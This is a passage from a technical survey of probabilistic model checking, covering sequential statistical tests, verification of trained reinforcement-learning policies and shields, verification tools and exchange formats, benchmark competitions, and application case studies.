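One way to construct the interval is to bet against each candidate value $q$ for a coin's probability of heads. We start with a wealth of 1. Before each toss, we predict the probability of heads from the tosses so far. After the toss, we multiply the wealth by the probability we predicted for the outcome and divide it by the outcome's probability under $q$. If $q$ is correct, the expected wealth stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. We therefore reject $q$ as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\delta$. The interval consists of the values not yet rejected.

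Suppose we predict heads with probability (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) and the coin keeps showing heads. After $n$ tosses, the wealth against $q=1/2$ is $2^n/(n+1)$. It is 93 after ten tosses and 171 after eleven, so with $\delta=0.01$ we can reject a fair coin after the eleventh.

Kueffner and colleagues extend this test from one probability to an action's whole distribution over successors. Their "value test" directly bounds the average value of the successors, which is all value iteration needs, without an interval for each transition. They divide $\delta$ among the state-action pairs once, at the start, so each new sample can immediately improve the bounds and influence which action to sample next.

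They compared 20 methods on grey-box benchmarks, with a limit of 120 seconds per run. A method's score is the average factor by which it needed more samples than the best method on each model:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test, updated after every sample | 1.3 |
| Betting test for each transition, updated after every sample | 1.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson with $\delta$ split over time, updated after every sample | 1.6 |
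| Clopper–Pearson, best version with separate rounds | 5.9 |
| Hoeffding, $\delta$ halved each round | 22 |
| Corrected version of the 2019 algorithm | 50 |

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, performs almost as well as the new tests when the algorithm updates its bounds after every sample. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining sampling and solving, and less from the new statistics. The value test takes more computation and timed out on one model. Kueffner and colleagues still recommend it in most cases, because observing a real system usually requires far more resources than analysing the data.

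## Checking trained reinforcement-learning policies

The sampling methods above deal with systems whose probabilities are unknown. For a trained agent, however, the simulator used for training often provides a model, but it is unclear what the policy will do in it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy, which is usually a neural network that maps each state to an action. Training optimises the average reward, which does not by itself keep the probability of an accident below a limit. Once training has finished, the policy is fixed, so a model checker can analyse the Markov chain it induces.

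### Building only what the policy reaches

COOL-MC, a tool from 2022 that connects trained policies to Storm, builds this chain without first building the MDP:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give the state to the network and read off its action.
3. Add the possible next states of this action, with their probabilities, and ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until no more appear.
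5. Check the finished Markov chain.

Suppose a network chooses action b in both I and B of the five-state example. The tool adds B, then Goal and Fail, and stops. It never creates T, because no run under this policy reaches it. The tool can also stop exploring at any state where the property's outcome is already settled, so different properties can produce chains of different sizes.

The construction can save many states when the actions determine where the system goes, but it saves none if chance alone can lead to every state. In First Orchard, the die can produce every arrangement of fruit and every raven position whatever the players choose, so every policy's chain has all 22,469 states.

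Randomised policies lose much of the advantage too. If the policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the chain's transition probabilities are

$$P^\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbf{P}(s,a)(s'),$$

and the tool has to follow every action whose probability is not zero. Many networks give every action at least a tiny probability. The chain then contains every state that the MDP can reach, although it is still easier to solve because no choices remain. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared two such policies for a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. Both chains had 496 states and 2,080 transitions, but the policies reached the other side with different probabilities, 0.621 and 0.7. Always taking the most likely action would give a smaller chain, but the result would then hold only for that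 deterministic policy.

The construction uses only the network's outputs, so the number of layers and the training method do not matter. One of the two road-crossing policies was a simulated quantum circuit. Checking it took 84 seconds, compared with 4 for the classical network, because every query required simulating the circuit. Gross also added hardware noise to the circuit, which changed the action probabilities but required no change to the method.

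### Platelets and bridges

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a policy for ordering blood platelets, which expire after about five days. The state records the day of the week, the stock at each age and the pending order. The policy network sets the order size, up to a stock limit of 30 units, and demand is random. Training penalised each missing unit five times as heavily as each expired one.

In a second paper with the same main title, Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, examined maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), and a shared budget pays for repairs and replacements. In most states, the network chooses among 63 combinations of measures. The table compares both policies with the lowest probabilities that any policy can achieve, which Storm computed on the full MDPs:

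| Event | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Trained policy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets run out within 200 steps | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 0.029 | 3.1 · 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Stock reaches its limit within 200 steps | 1,684,220 | 5,115 | 0.0105 | 0 |
| A bridge fails | 156,579 | 27,856 | 0.0355 | 0 |
| A bridge becomes critical | 156,579 | 13,766 | 0.119 | 0 |

For the bridges, the number of transitions fell even more than the number of states, from about 51 million to 227,468. Building and checking the chain for bridge failure took 51 seconds.

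In the platelet model, the trained policy runs out of platelets within 100 days (200 steps, at two per day) with probability 2.9%. A single policy may not achieve both platelet minima. For example, never ordering keeps the stock below its limit but soon leaves the blood bank empty. Finding the best compromise would require a multi-objective query.

Storm could solve the full MDP in both studies, so neither needed the smaller induced chain. The policies it computed were much safer on these measures than the trained ones. For models of this size, computing a policy directly is a serious alternative to training one. Gross argues that as models become more detailed, the induced chain remains manageable for longer than the full MDP.

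The reward function may explain part of the bridge policy's failure rate. A step earns a reward only if the episode continues afterward. The last step earns nothing whether or not a bridge fails, so the agent has no incentive to prevent a failure at that step. The policy had only about a one-in-a-million chance of using up its budget, so a lack of money does not explain the failures.

More specific queries can show how failures happen. With probability 0.015, the platelet stock stays at five units or more until it drops straight to zero. About half of the shortages therefore come without a low-stock warning.

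A user can also change the policy and rebuild the chain. Replacing every order of 14 units with one of 6 hardly affected either platelet probability. Gross rounded the first bridge's condition to three levels before passing it to the network, and the failure probability remained about 3.5%. This suggests that the policy does not need precise ratings for that bridge.

The platelet model simplifies data from one Dutch blood bank. Most transition probabilities in the bridge model are artificial, and the model assumes that inspectors always rate a bridge correctly. The percentages therefore describe these policies in these models and do not estimate the risk to real patients or bridges.

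### Networks written by a language model

A policy network can be made without training. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (November 2026) had two large language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write every weight of small policy networks as numbers in their answers. Each language model received the PRISM program, the PCTL property, a description of the environment and the shape of the network.

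This is possible because the networks can express simple rules exactly. Their neurons compute $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$. For a whole-number input such as a taxi's fuel level, the difference

$$\mathrm{relu}(\mathit{fuel}-3)-\mathrm{relu}(\mathit{fuel}-4)$$

is 1 if there are at least 4 units of fuel and 0 otherwise. Another neuron can combine several such tests with "and", and a large weight then selects the action.

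In the first of three stages, the language model writes a network and lists some states with the intended action for each, so that a program can detect faulty weights. Next, it receives states where the network's choice differs from the optimal actions that Storm computed, and edits the weights. Finally, COOL-MC checks the policy against the property. If the policy violates it, the language model receives the computed probability and examples of the policy's behaviour, and tries again.

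The main experiment had 18 runs, three for each combination of language model and environment. The environments were a slippery 4 × 4 grid, a taxi that has to complete two jobs without running out of fuel, and a simplified stock market. All 18 networks reached the optimal probability after the first stage, which was 0.822 on the grid and 1 in the other two environments.

Two of the taxi networks succeeded with probability 1 even though they picked an optimal action in only 39% of the states, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. When Gross tested the six taxi networks on three jobs without changing them, four still succeeded with probability 1, while the other two never completed the third job.

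Six further runs used a stricter requirement, under which the taxi must have at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carries a passenger, until both jobs are done. In one of these runs, the first network satisfied the requirement with probability 1. The repair on example data then raised the network's share of optimal actions from 37.9% to 98.4%, but lowered the probability of satisfying the requirement to 0. Model checking revealed the problem, and one more round of editing fixed it. All six runs ended with a policy that met the requirement.

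A policy can choose the right action in almost every state and still always fail, because one wrong action is enough if every run includes it. In the five-state example, the policy that alternates between I and B forever is wrong only in I, where it chooses b.

These environments have at most 16,496 states, and the networks have at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The language models may have seen the public PRISM programs during training. They also often miscounted, so 40 of their 95 answers described a network of the wrong shape. The program rejected these answers before any model checking.

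Gross also cites earlier work that verifies policies in which a language model itself chooses the actions. Because a language model samples its answers, it may choose different actions when asked about the same state twice. An exact check therefore needs either one fixed action per state or the probability of each action.

### Agents that see only observations

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a policy chooses actions from observations alone, and several states can produce the same observation. Checking a given policy is still easy if it has finite memory. As in an ordinary MDP, the policy induces a Markov chain in which each state pairs a state of the model with a memory state. Solving this chain takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the policy's controller.

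The undecidable problem is to find out whether some policy avoids bad states forever with a probability above a given threshold. Even so, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, prove that whenever such a policy exists, one with finite memory exists too. Their argument uses beliefs, which are the probabilities of the possible current states given everything observed so far:

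1. With probability 1, a run that stays safe forever reaches a belief from which some policy can guarantee safety with probability 1.
2. For some number $d$, enough of these runs do so within $d$ steps to keep the total probability above the threshold.
3. A controller can remember the first $d$ steps and then switch to a finite-memory policy that is safe from the belief it has reached.

A program could therefore try ever larger controllers and check each one. It would eventually find a suitable controller if one exists, but would otherwise search forever.

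In practice, tools compute bounds on the best achievable probability of safety. Any controller they check gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, they can assume that the agent sees the exact state, since extra information never makes the best result worse. This upper bound is often too optimistic, so Storm and PRISM can also explore part of the belief MDP, whose states are beliefs. There are usually infinitely many beliefs, so the tool has to stop exploring at some point and use bounds for the beliefs it hasn't explored.

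Chakraborty and colleagues combine a sampling-based planner with Storm. The planner suggests actions for individual histories, and a learning algorithm generalises them into a finite controller, which Storm then checks. If the controller is not safe enough, the algorithm searches the runs that lead to bad states for a point where the controller and the planner choose different actions, and refines the controller there.

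In one example, a robot sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. It must stay safe with probability above 0.7. The first controller always moves right and leaves the grid within four moves with probability $0.9^4\approx 0.66$. The refined controller counts three moves to the right, then goes up and down between two safe cells. It needs four memory states and stays safe with probability $0.9^3=0.729$. The method is certain to finish only if the planner's own policy is good enough and needs only finite memory. If the controller fails and the algorithm finds no difference between it and the planner's policy, the algorithm stops without a solution.

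### Dividing a continuous state space into cells

Evaluating the network one state at a time does not work when states include continuous quantities such as a robot's position or speed, which take infinitely many values. One solution is to divide the state space into finitely many cells and compute a range for the probability of moving from one cell to another. The robust and cooperative values of the resulting interval model are bounds for the original system.

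Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, use a simple control problem that can illustrate this. A controller halves the deviation $x$ in every step, and a random disturbance $w$, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, is added:

$$x'=0.5\,x+w.$$

For the cell from 0 to 0.2, the probability that the next value is non-negative is 0.5 from $x=0$ and 1 from $x=0.2$. The interval model must therefore use the range from 0.5 to 1 for the whole cell. For a cell from 0 to 0.1, the range shrinks to 0.5–0.75. Smaller cells give tighter bounds, but with six variables, ten cells per variable already make a million cells.

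With a neural policy, the tool must also determine which actions the network can select anywhere in a cell. It has to bound the network's output over the whole cell, using the network's weights and layers, because the network may select different actions between any points that are tested. If the tool cannot rule out an action, the interval model must include it, which loosens the bounds computed from that model.

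### Learning a finite model

If the dynamics are unknown or too complicated, an agent can learn a finite model while it learns its policy. One network assigns each observation to one of finitely many abstract states, and the agent estimates the transitions between these states. Storm can then check the policy on the learned model.

A result computed on a learned model is useful only with a bound on the difference between the model and the environment. If the probability of moving from any state to any set of next states differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two, the probability of an event within $n$ steps differs by at most $n\varepsilon$. For 200 steps and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the error can be as large as 0.02, which is too large to confirm a failure probability below 0.01.

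*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) states that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the data always come from the same distribution. That assumption fails when the policy changes. Delgrange describes a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot discovers a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but it has hardly any data from there and has never seen the forklifts that use the shortcut. Delgrange proposes updating the error bounds during learning and marking such regions as uncertified.

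### Value functions as certificates

A supermartingale certificate proves, without dividing the state space, that a policy reaches a target with probability 1. It assigns each state $s$ a non-negative number $W(s)$ whose expected value falls by at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$ in every step before the target. Since $W$ cannot become negative, this decrease cannot continue forever, and the expected number of steps from $s$ to the target is at most $W(s)/\varepsilon$.

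The usual way to find a certificate is constrained optimisation, which scales poorly to large or continuous state spaces. Abate and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can provide one, because many of its algorithms already estimate the value $V(s)$, the expected discounted reward from each state. For a target that the policy must reach infinitely often, they give a reward of 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere. If the policy succeeds with probability 1 and the expected time to the target has a common upper bound for all states the policy can reach, then

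$$W(s)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-V(s)$$

is a valid certificate, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The intuition is that a state outside the target earns no reward, so its value is $\gamma$ times the average value of its successors. That average is therefore larger than the state's value by a factor of $1/\gamma$. As the run continues, the value rises on average and $W$ falls.

For the policy that always plays t in the five-state example, with $\gamma=0.9$, Goal has $V=10$ and $W=0$. The other states that the policy can reach have these values:

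| State | $V$ | $W$ | Expected $W$ after one step | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3.69 | 6.31 | 5.90 | 0.41 |
| T | 7.80 | 2.20 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| B | 3.32 | 6.68 | 6.31 | 0.37 |

The decrease is always at least 0.369, so the policy reaches Goal with probability 1 and takes at most $6.31/0.369\approx 17.1$ steps on average from I. The exact average is 14. If the policy instead plays b in I and B, it can reach Fail, where $W$ stays at 10 forever, so the check fails.

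Abate and colleagues extend the theorem to all LTL properties that hold with probability 1. They form the product of the model and an automaton whose conditions have the form "if the run visits $A$ infinitely often, it also visits $B$ infinitely often", where $A$ and $B$ are sets of states. The certificate must decrease in $A$ outside $B$, must not increase outside both sets, and may increase in $B$. The reward then also counts states from which the run will never visit $A$ or $B$ again, so the user has to know which states these are. A second design avoids this by rewarding visits to $B$ and penalising visits to $A$ outside $B$. However, to set the size of the reward, the user needs a bound on the expected number of visits to $A$ before the next visit to $B$.

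The theorems also cover continuous states, but the experiments used only a 20 × 20 grid, where the values can be computed exactly. For each of eight LTL properties, the team tested one policy that satisfied it with probability 1 and one that did not. The certificates were valid for all eight satisfying policies and failed for the others, which matched PRISM's results.

In a continuous model, a neural network would have to approximate the values. Small errors are acceptable. In the five-state example, each value could be wrong by up to 0.18 and $W$ would still decrease everywhere before Goal. But a proof of the decrease would still have to cover infinitely many states, which requires knowledge of the dynamics and bounds on the network's output. The theorems also apply only to properties that hold with probability 1. Other supermartingale certificates, such as those for parametric models, can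 prove smaller probabilities.

### Shields

The methods described so far assess a policy before it is used, while a shield checks individual actions as the agent learns or runs. Shields for systems without probabilities date from 2015, and Tempest, a tool built on Storm, has computed shields for probabilistic models since 2021. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, which connects Tempest to common Python libraries for reinforcement learning.

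TempestPy calculates a risk for every action in every state:

$$\mathrm{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbf{P}(s,a)(s')\cdot p_{\min}(s'),$$

where $p_{\min}(s')$ is the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s'$. The risk of an action thus assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold $\delta$. If every action does, it allows only the least risky ones.

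A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but it can bias learning because the agent may not observe the result of the action it chose.

In the five-state example, action b in B has a 0.5 risk of reaching Fail, and all other actions before Goal and Fail have a risk of 0. A shield with $\delta=0.1$ therefore blocks only b in B, and the system can never reach Fail. However, the agent may still move between I and B forever and never reach Goal. The shield also lowers the best probability of reaching Goal within two steps from 0.5 to 0.08.

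When the threshold $\delta$ is above 0, the total risk of a run can be much higher than $\delta$. Suppose a state has a completely safe action and a risky one that leads to an accident with probability 0.01 and otherwise back to the same state. A shield with $\delta=0.01$ allows the risky action every time. An agent that takes it 100 times has an accident with probability $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$. To find the total risk, one can check the Markov chain induced by the agent and the shield together. With $\delta=0$, the agent stays safe with probability 1 if it starts in a state from which this is possible.

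Pranger and Könighofer tested shields in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could slip into lava. With shields at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. Without a shield, it also learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava. In the other grid world, an opponent tried to catch the agent, and the shield used $\delta=0$. The shielded agent learned to reach its goal and avoid capture, while the unshielded one did badly at both. Shields improved learning in both grid worlds, but they can rule out faster routes in other environments.

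TempestPy needs a model, but the model can leave out everything that does not affect safety. The user can treat another agent whose behaviour is unknown as an opponent, as in a stochastic game. The user must also supply a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. The tool currently stores every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

### What each method needs to know

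| Method | Required knowledge of the environment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Induced Markov chain | Transition probabilities in every state the policy can reach | Probability for this policy |
| Controller for a POMDP | Transition probabilities and the observation in each state | Probability for this controller |
| Division into cells | Bounds on the probabilities of moving between cells | Lower and upper bounds |
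| Learned finite model | Samples from the environment or a simulator, and a bound on the model's error | Probability with an error bound |
| Supermartingale certificate | Enough about the dynamics to bound the expected next value everywhere | Proof for all states covered |
| Shield | A model of everything that affects safety | Limit on the risk of each action |

A learned model requires the least knowledge in advance, but its error bound is the hardest part to establish. A shield requires explicit transition probabilities for every available action, while an induced chain requires them only for the actions the policy takes. However, an induced chain has to be rebuilt whenever the agent's policy changes, while a shield remains valid.

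If the environment changes, all these results may become invalid. Delgrange suggests letting a language model write a new PRISM program from recent observations and then using a model checker to test the program against the requirements. In the warehouse example, the robot could update its program when it finds a corridor blocked. The new program might still describe the warehouse wrongly, and checking it against the requirements would not reveal that.

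## Tools, benchmarks and what case studies found

Most results in the earlier sections came from PRISM, Storm or the Modest Toolset. All three are general-purpose tools, but their developers had different aims.

PRISM is the oldest of these tools, first released in September 2001 according to its website, which dates version 4.10 to January 2026. Its developers aim for breadth and ease of use, with a simple modelling language and a graphical interface for running simulations and inspecting policies. PRISM handles Markov chains, MDPs, partially observable MDPs and the interval versions of all three. It also handles probabilistic timed automata and continuous-time Markov chains, in which the system waits for a random time in each state. A separate edition, PRISM-games, analyses stochastic games. New methods can take a few years to reach users. For example, interval iteration was proposed in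 2014 and added to PRISM in version 4.4 in 2017.

Storm's developers began work on it in 2012 and concentrated on speed and on making it usable inside other programs. It has a C++ core and a Python interface. Besides the PRISM language, it reads Petri nets and fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into a system failure. It also supports parametric models and Markov automata, which combine an MDP's choices with random delays. The developers announced version 1.14.0 on 20 August (Storm, 2026).

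The Modest Toolset specialises in systems where timing matters. Its language can describe clocks, random delays and quantities that change continuously, such as temperature. The toolset includes mcsta, which can keep very large models on disk, and modes, a statistical model checker. It was at version 3.1 when Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues reported on a 2020 tool competition in *On Correctness, Precision, and Performance in Quantitative Verification*.

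Hartmanns and colleagues note that all the model checkers in these competitions use some form of value iteration by default. In 2020, PRISM switched to interval iteration when the rules required a guaranteed error bound, while Storm and mcsta switched to optimistic value iteration.

### Exchange formats

JANI, introduced in 2017, is a shared format for model descriptions, which users need to combine or compare tools. Like a PRISM program, a JANI file describes components with variables and commands, but it is written in JSON, which programs can read easily. A developer whose tool supports JANI can test it on models translated from many languages without writing a parser for each.

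A tool that reads a JANI file still has to generate the states. Some models also have no short description, for example because a program generated them at random or bisimulation merged their states. Listing every state of such a model in the PRISM language produces huge files that tools read slowly. The alternative was a text format specific to one tool. The path-shortcutting program by Matsumoto and colleagues, for instance, accepts only Storm's own format, so they had to convert their PRISM models first.

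The Unified Markov Binary format, UMB, stores the finished states and transitions. Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026), in *UMB*, organise a model in three layers: each state has choices, and each choice has branches that lead to next states. If we number the states of the five-state MDP from 0 in the order I, T, B, Goal, Fail, four lists describe all its transitions:

```
state-to-choices       0 2 3 5 6 7
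choice-to-branches     0 2 3 5 6 8 9 10
branch-to-target       0 1 2 3 2 0 3 4 3 4
branch-to-probability  0.9 0.1 1 0.8 0.2 1 0.5 0.5 1 1
```

To look up B, which is state 2, a program reads entries 2 and 3 of the first list, counting from zero. These are 3 and 5, so B has choices 3 and 4. Choice 4 is action b. Entries 4 and 5 of the second list are 6 and 8, so choice 4 has branches 6 and 7, which lead to Goal and Fail with probability 0.5 each. A lookup takes the same time however large the model is. The real files hold these lists in binary form, and mcsta can work on them without converting them.

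Further files can add action names, labels and rewards. Storing two numbers per branch instead of one gives an interval MDP. UMB can represent combinations that tools do not yet support, such as partially observable stochastic games. It does not yet cover parametric models or models with real-valued clocks.

On 36 benchmark models, loading a UMB file was much faster than either generating the states from a PRISM or JANI description or reading Storm's text format. The UMB files were about as large as Storm's text files.

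The UMB format also lets users combine the strengths of different tools. For a model of an attack on Bitcoin, Storm generated 11,475 states, reduced them to 7,551 by bisimulation and wrote a UMB file in under 3 seconds. mcsta, which has a better algorithm for the time-bounded property being checked, finished the analysis in another 13 seconds, while Storm alone had not finished after two minutes.

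PRISM supports UMB from version 4.10. Storm (2026) added it in version 1.13.0 in May and completed support in August. Andriushchenko and colleagues run nightly tests in which tools read each other's files. During development, these tests revealed many small differences in how the tools read and wrote models.

### The benchmark set and the competitions

The Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set contained 78 models in 2020. They include network protocols, planning problems, fault trees and biological systems, each in its original language and in JANI. Many have parameters, such as the number of processes, that control the model's size.

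The QComp competitions draw on this collection. *The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, by Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, reports on the first round, which compared nine tools on 100 instances. The organisers chose not to name a winner.

In that round, a result counted as correct if its relative error was at most 10⁻³. The participants knew the reference results, so they could have picked the loosest stopping threshold that still passed on each instance. They agreed to use a threshold of 10⁻⁶ for value iteration, but this put tools with guaranteed error bounds at a disadvantage, because computing a guarantee takes longer.

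The 2020 round therefore had separate tracks:

| Track | Largest relative error | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | Always |
| Floating-point correct | 10⁻¹⁴ | Always, apart from rounding errors |
| ε-correct | 10⁻⁶ | Always |
| Probably ε-correct | 0.05 | With probability 0.95 |
| Often ε-correct | 10⁻³ | No guarantee |

The organisers checked results against reference values, which existed for most instances. In the floating-point track, mcsta gave nine wrong results, and Storm gave seven with fixed settings. In the ε-correct track, the only wrong result came from Storm with fixed settings.

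The required precision affected the ranking. On Markov chains with discrete or continuous time, the general-purpose tools solved these numbers of instances correctly with their default settings:

| Tool | Error up to 0.05, with probability 0.95 | Error up to 10⁻³, no guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, automatic settings | 32 | 33 |
| modes | 27 | 19 |
| Storm, fixed settings | 25 | 26 |
| PRISM | 22 | 24 |
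| mcsta | 17 | 15 |

With the looser requirement, modes needed only a few seconds for more than 20 instances. Reducing the error by a factor of 50 takes about 2,500 times as many simulated runs but has little effect on the exhaustive tools. The counts also depend on which languages a tool supports. PRISM supports only its own, so it could not be used on some of the instances.

Storm's settings also affected how many instances it solved. The ε-correct track had 43 instances that PRISM, mcsta and Storm all supported. With fixed settings, Storm solved 36 of them, the same number as PRISM. With automatic settings, which use features of the model such as the number of components to choose among four configurations, it solved 42. It also solved 42 when its developers chose settings by hand for each instance. A benchmark result therefore applies to a tool in a particular configuration, and an ordinary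 user may not know which configuration is best.

### Harder problems in the 2023 round

The 2023 round covered newer kinds of problem, with 19 tools in ten categories. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* reports that PRISM, Storm and ePMC gave conflicting results on 12 of 46 multi-objective queries, although all three used the same algorithm, based on value iteration. The organisers kept these queries in the speed comparison because the right answers were hard to determine. Storm was the fastest, but some of the measured times must be for wrong answers.

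Another category tested tools that estimate the probability of very rare events. Such events almost never occur in ordinary simulation, so these tools either make them more likely and correct for the change, or restart many copies of promising runs. In one model with three queues, the tools estimate how likely the second queue is to reach six customers.

DFTRES, a simulator designed for fault trees, did extremely well at estimating the probability that the queue fills up before it empties. Its estimate was 9.2 · 10⁻¹⁰, with a confidence interval about a thousand times narrower than that of another simulator, FIG. But for the probability that the queue fills up within 565 time units, its estimate after 30 minutes was 1.3 · 10⁻⁸, and the true value of 9.0 · 10⁻⁸ was far outside its 95% confidence interval. FIG and modes both came close to the true value. A benchmark with only the first question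 would have made DFTRES look like the best choice for this model.

### How the selection of benchmarks affects the outcome

Quatmann (2022), in *What is the Best Algorithm for Probabilistic Model Checking?*, compared optimistic and sound value iteration in Storm on 374 queries. Both methods finished within two seconds on 285 of them, which were too easy to contribute much to the comparison, and 18 remained unsolved after half an hour. The conclusion that optimistic value iteration is usually faster therefore rests on the other 71 queries, though it agrees with earlier measurements in mcsta.

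A benchmark collection can also leave out the models that cause difficulties. The conference version of the algorithm comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues had no models with nontrivial end components. For the journal version, they built a new benchmark set that includes such models and used it to check their earlier conclusions.

Specialised tools can look weak for similar reasons. STAMINA explores the most probable part of a very large or infinite continuous-time model. The 2020 competition had no infinite models and only three instances of the type STAMINA supports, of which it solved one. This result is almost no evidence of how STAMINA performs on the biological models for which its developers built it. LTL methods also lack test cases, because few probabilistic models in the public collections come with complicated LTL requirements.

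For someone with a particular system to analyse, a few models with a similar structure are a better guide than the overall ranking.

### Case studies of protocols and hardware

Benchmarks measure how quickly a tool gets an answer. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' 2025 survey of applications describes many case studies, which show whether the answers were useful.

One case study concerns Herman's self-stabilisation protocol, a randomised algorithm that returns a ring of processes to a valid configuration from any starting point. In 2005, McIver and Morgan proved that the worst-case expected time grows with the square of the number of processes. They also conjectured which starting configurations take longest, and model checking supported the conjecture. A model checker can compute the expected time from every configuration of a ring of a given size, but checking individual sizes cannot prove the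 conjecture for all of them. Later papers gradually tightened the bounds, and a proof followed in 2016.

Researchers built several Markov chains with more than 10¹⁰ states to study how Bluetooth devices discover one another and how much this depends on details of the protocol. Storing one 8-byte value per state would take more than 80 GB, but the protocol's regular structure made the models suitable for decision diagrams. The researchers used the models to compare variants of the specification and to test how far the results depended on the modelling assumptions.

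NAND multiplexing is a fault-tolerant circuit design that uses redundancy to cope with manufacturing defects in very small components. Model checking a Markov chain of the design showed how slight changes in component reliability affect the reliability of the whole circuit. It also revealed a flaw in an earlier published analysis and corrected the result.

### Attacks and causes of failure

An early security study examined how an attacker could discover a bank customer's PIN by sending unexpected sequences of commands to the software interface that processes it. In the MDP, the attacker chooses the commands, so an optimal policy is an optimal attack. The model checker generated such attacks automatically, and a designer can use them to see which command sequences the interface should not allow.

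Engineers compared two designs of an airbag system against the relevant safety standards. They used model checking as part of a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways components can fail and the effects of each failure. They also identified the causes of the safety violations they found.

Finding the cause of a violation takes more work than in ordinary model checking, where one bad path is enough to refute a requirement. In the five-state example, the policy that plays t in I and b in B reaches Fail with probability 0.1, which would violate a limit of 0.05. The most likely path to Fail has probability 0.01, and the next ones have 0.009, 0.0081 and so on, decreasing as the run waits longer in I. It takes the seven most likely paths together to exceed 0.05. All seven pass through T and B, so the engineer knows to look there.

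### Continuous time and the logic CSL

A continuous-time Markov chain models events that can happen at any moment, such as failures and chemical reactions. It gives a rate $R(s,s')$ for each transition. Let $E(s)$ be the sum of the rates out of $s$. The system is still in $s$ after time $t$ with probability $e^{-E(s)t}$, and when it leaves, it moves to $s'$ with probability $R(s,s')/E(s)$.

Suppose a plant has two pumps, each of which fails at a rate of 0.01 per hour. One repair crew fixes pumps at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and the plant is down when both pumps have failed. Let $e_2$ and $e_1$ be the expected times until the plant goes down, starting with two pumps or one pump working. Then

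$$e_2 = \frac{1}{0.02} + e_1, \qquad e_1 = \frac{1}{0.51} + \frac{0.50}{0.51}\,e_2,$$

which gives $e_2 = 2{,}650$ hours. Without repairs, it would be 50 + 100 = 150 hours.

CSL, continuous stochastic logic, adapts PCTL to such models. Time bounds refer to real time instead of steps, and a new operator, S, describes the long run. With the reward operator added, three requirements for the plant are:

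| Formula | In English | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| `P<=0.01 [ F<=24 "down" ]` | The plant goes down within 24 hours with probability at most 0.01. | 0.0083 |
| `S>=0.99 [ !"down" ]` | In the long run, the plant is up at least 99% of the time. | 99.92% |
| `R>=200 [ F "down" ]` | The mean time until the plant first goes down is at least 200 hours. | 2,650 hours |

For a time-bounded formula, tools use uniformisation, which reduces the problem to step-bounded probabilities. They choose a rate $q$ at least as large as every $E(s)$ and let all states take steps at this common rate. States with a lower rate sometimes step back to themselves. If $x^k$ is the probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps, the probability of reaching it within time $t$ is

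$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} e^{-qt}\,\frac{(qt)^k}{k!}\;x^k.$$

The factor in front of $x^k$ is the probability of exactly $k$ steps in time $t$. Apart from rounding, stopping the sum early causes an error no larger than the probability of taking more steps than the sum includes. For the plant, with $q = 0.51$ and $t = 24$, summing the terms up to $k = 40$ keeps this error below 10⁻¹⁰.

### A signalling pathway tested in the laboratory

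Biologists use the same models for molecules, with reactions as transitions. They are often unsure whether the model is right, because nobody knows the mechanism for certain. In one study, researchers used model checking to predict how individual components affect the signalling pathway of fibroblast growth factor, a protein that carries signals between cells. Later laboratory experiments supported the predictions.

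Other biological studies in the survey reproduced what researchers already knew or believed. An analysis of heat treatment for cancer supported existing views on combining treatments, and a model of how sperm cells navigate agreed with earlier experiments. Predictions confirmed by later experiments are stronger evidence for a model, because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the data. Even so, a different mechanism might have produced the same predictions.

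### How applications have changed

Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorted about 400 application papers from PRISM's online bibliography by subject. The early papers dealt with randomised distributed algorithms and then communication protocols. Security, biology, safety-critical systems and hardware followed. Later work shifted towards computing policies, for cloud services as well as robots.

Some of these policies have run on real machines. In one long-term project, mobile robots in offices and care homes repeatedly solved multi-objective MDPs as their maps changed. In a real-world trial with underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors, the computed policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones. This trial is more direct evidence of practical value than a result computed on a model, though it covers only one application.

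Case studies now also cover football tactics, analysed with an MDP learned from match data, and interactions in the US Supreme Court, analysed with a Markov chain learned from transcripts.

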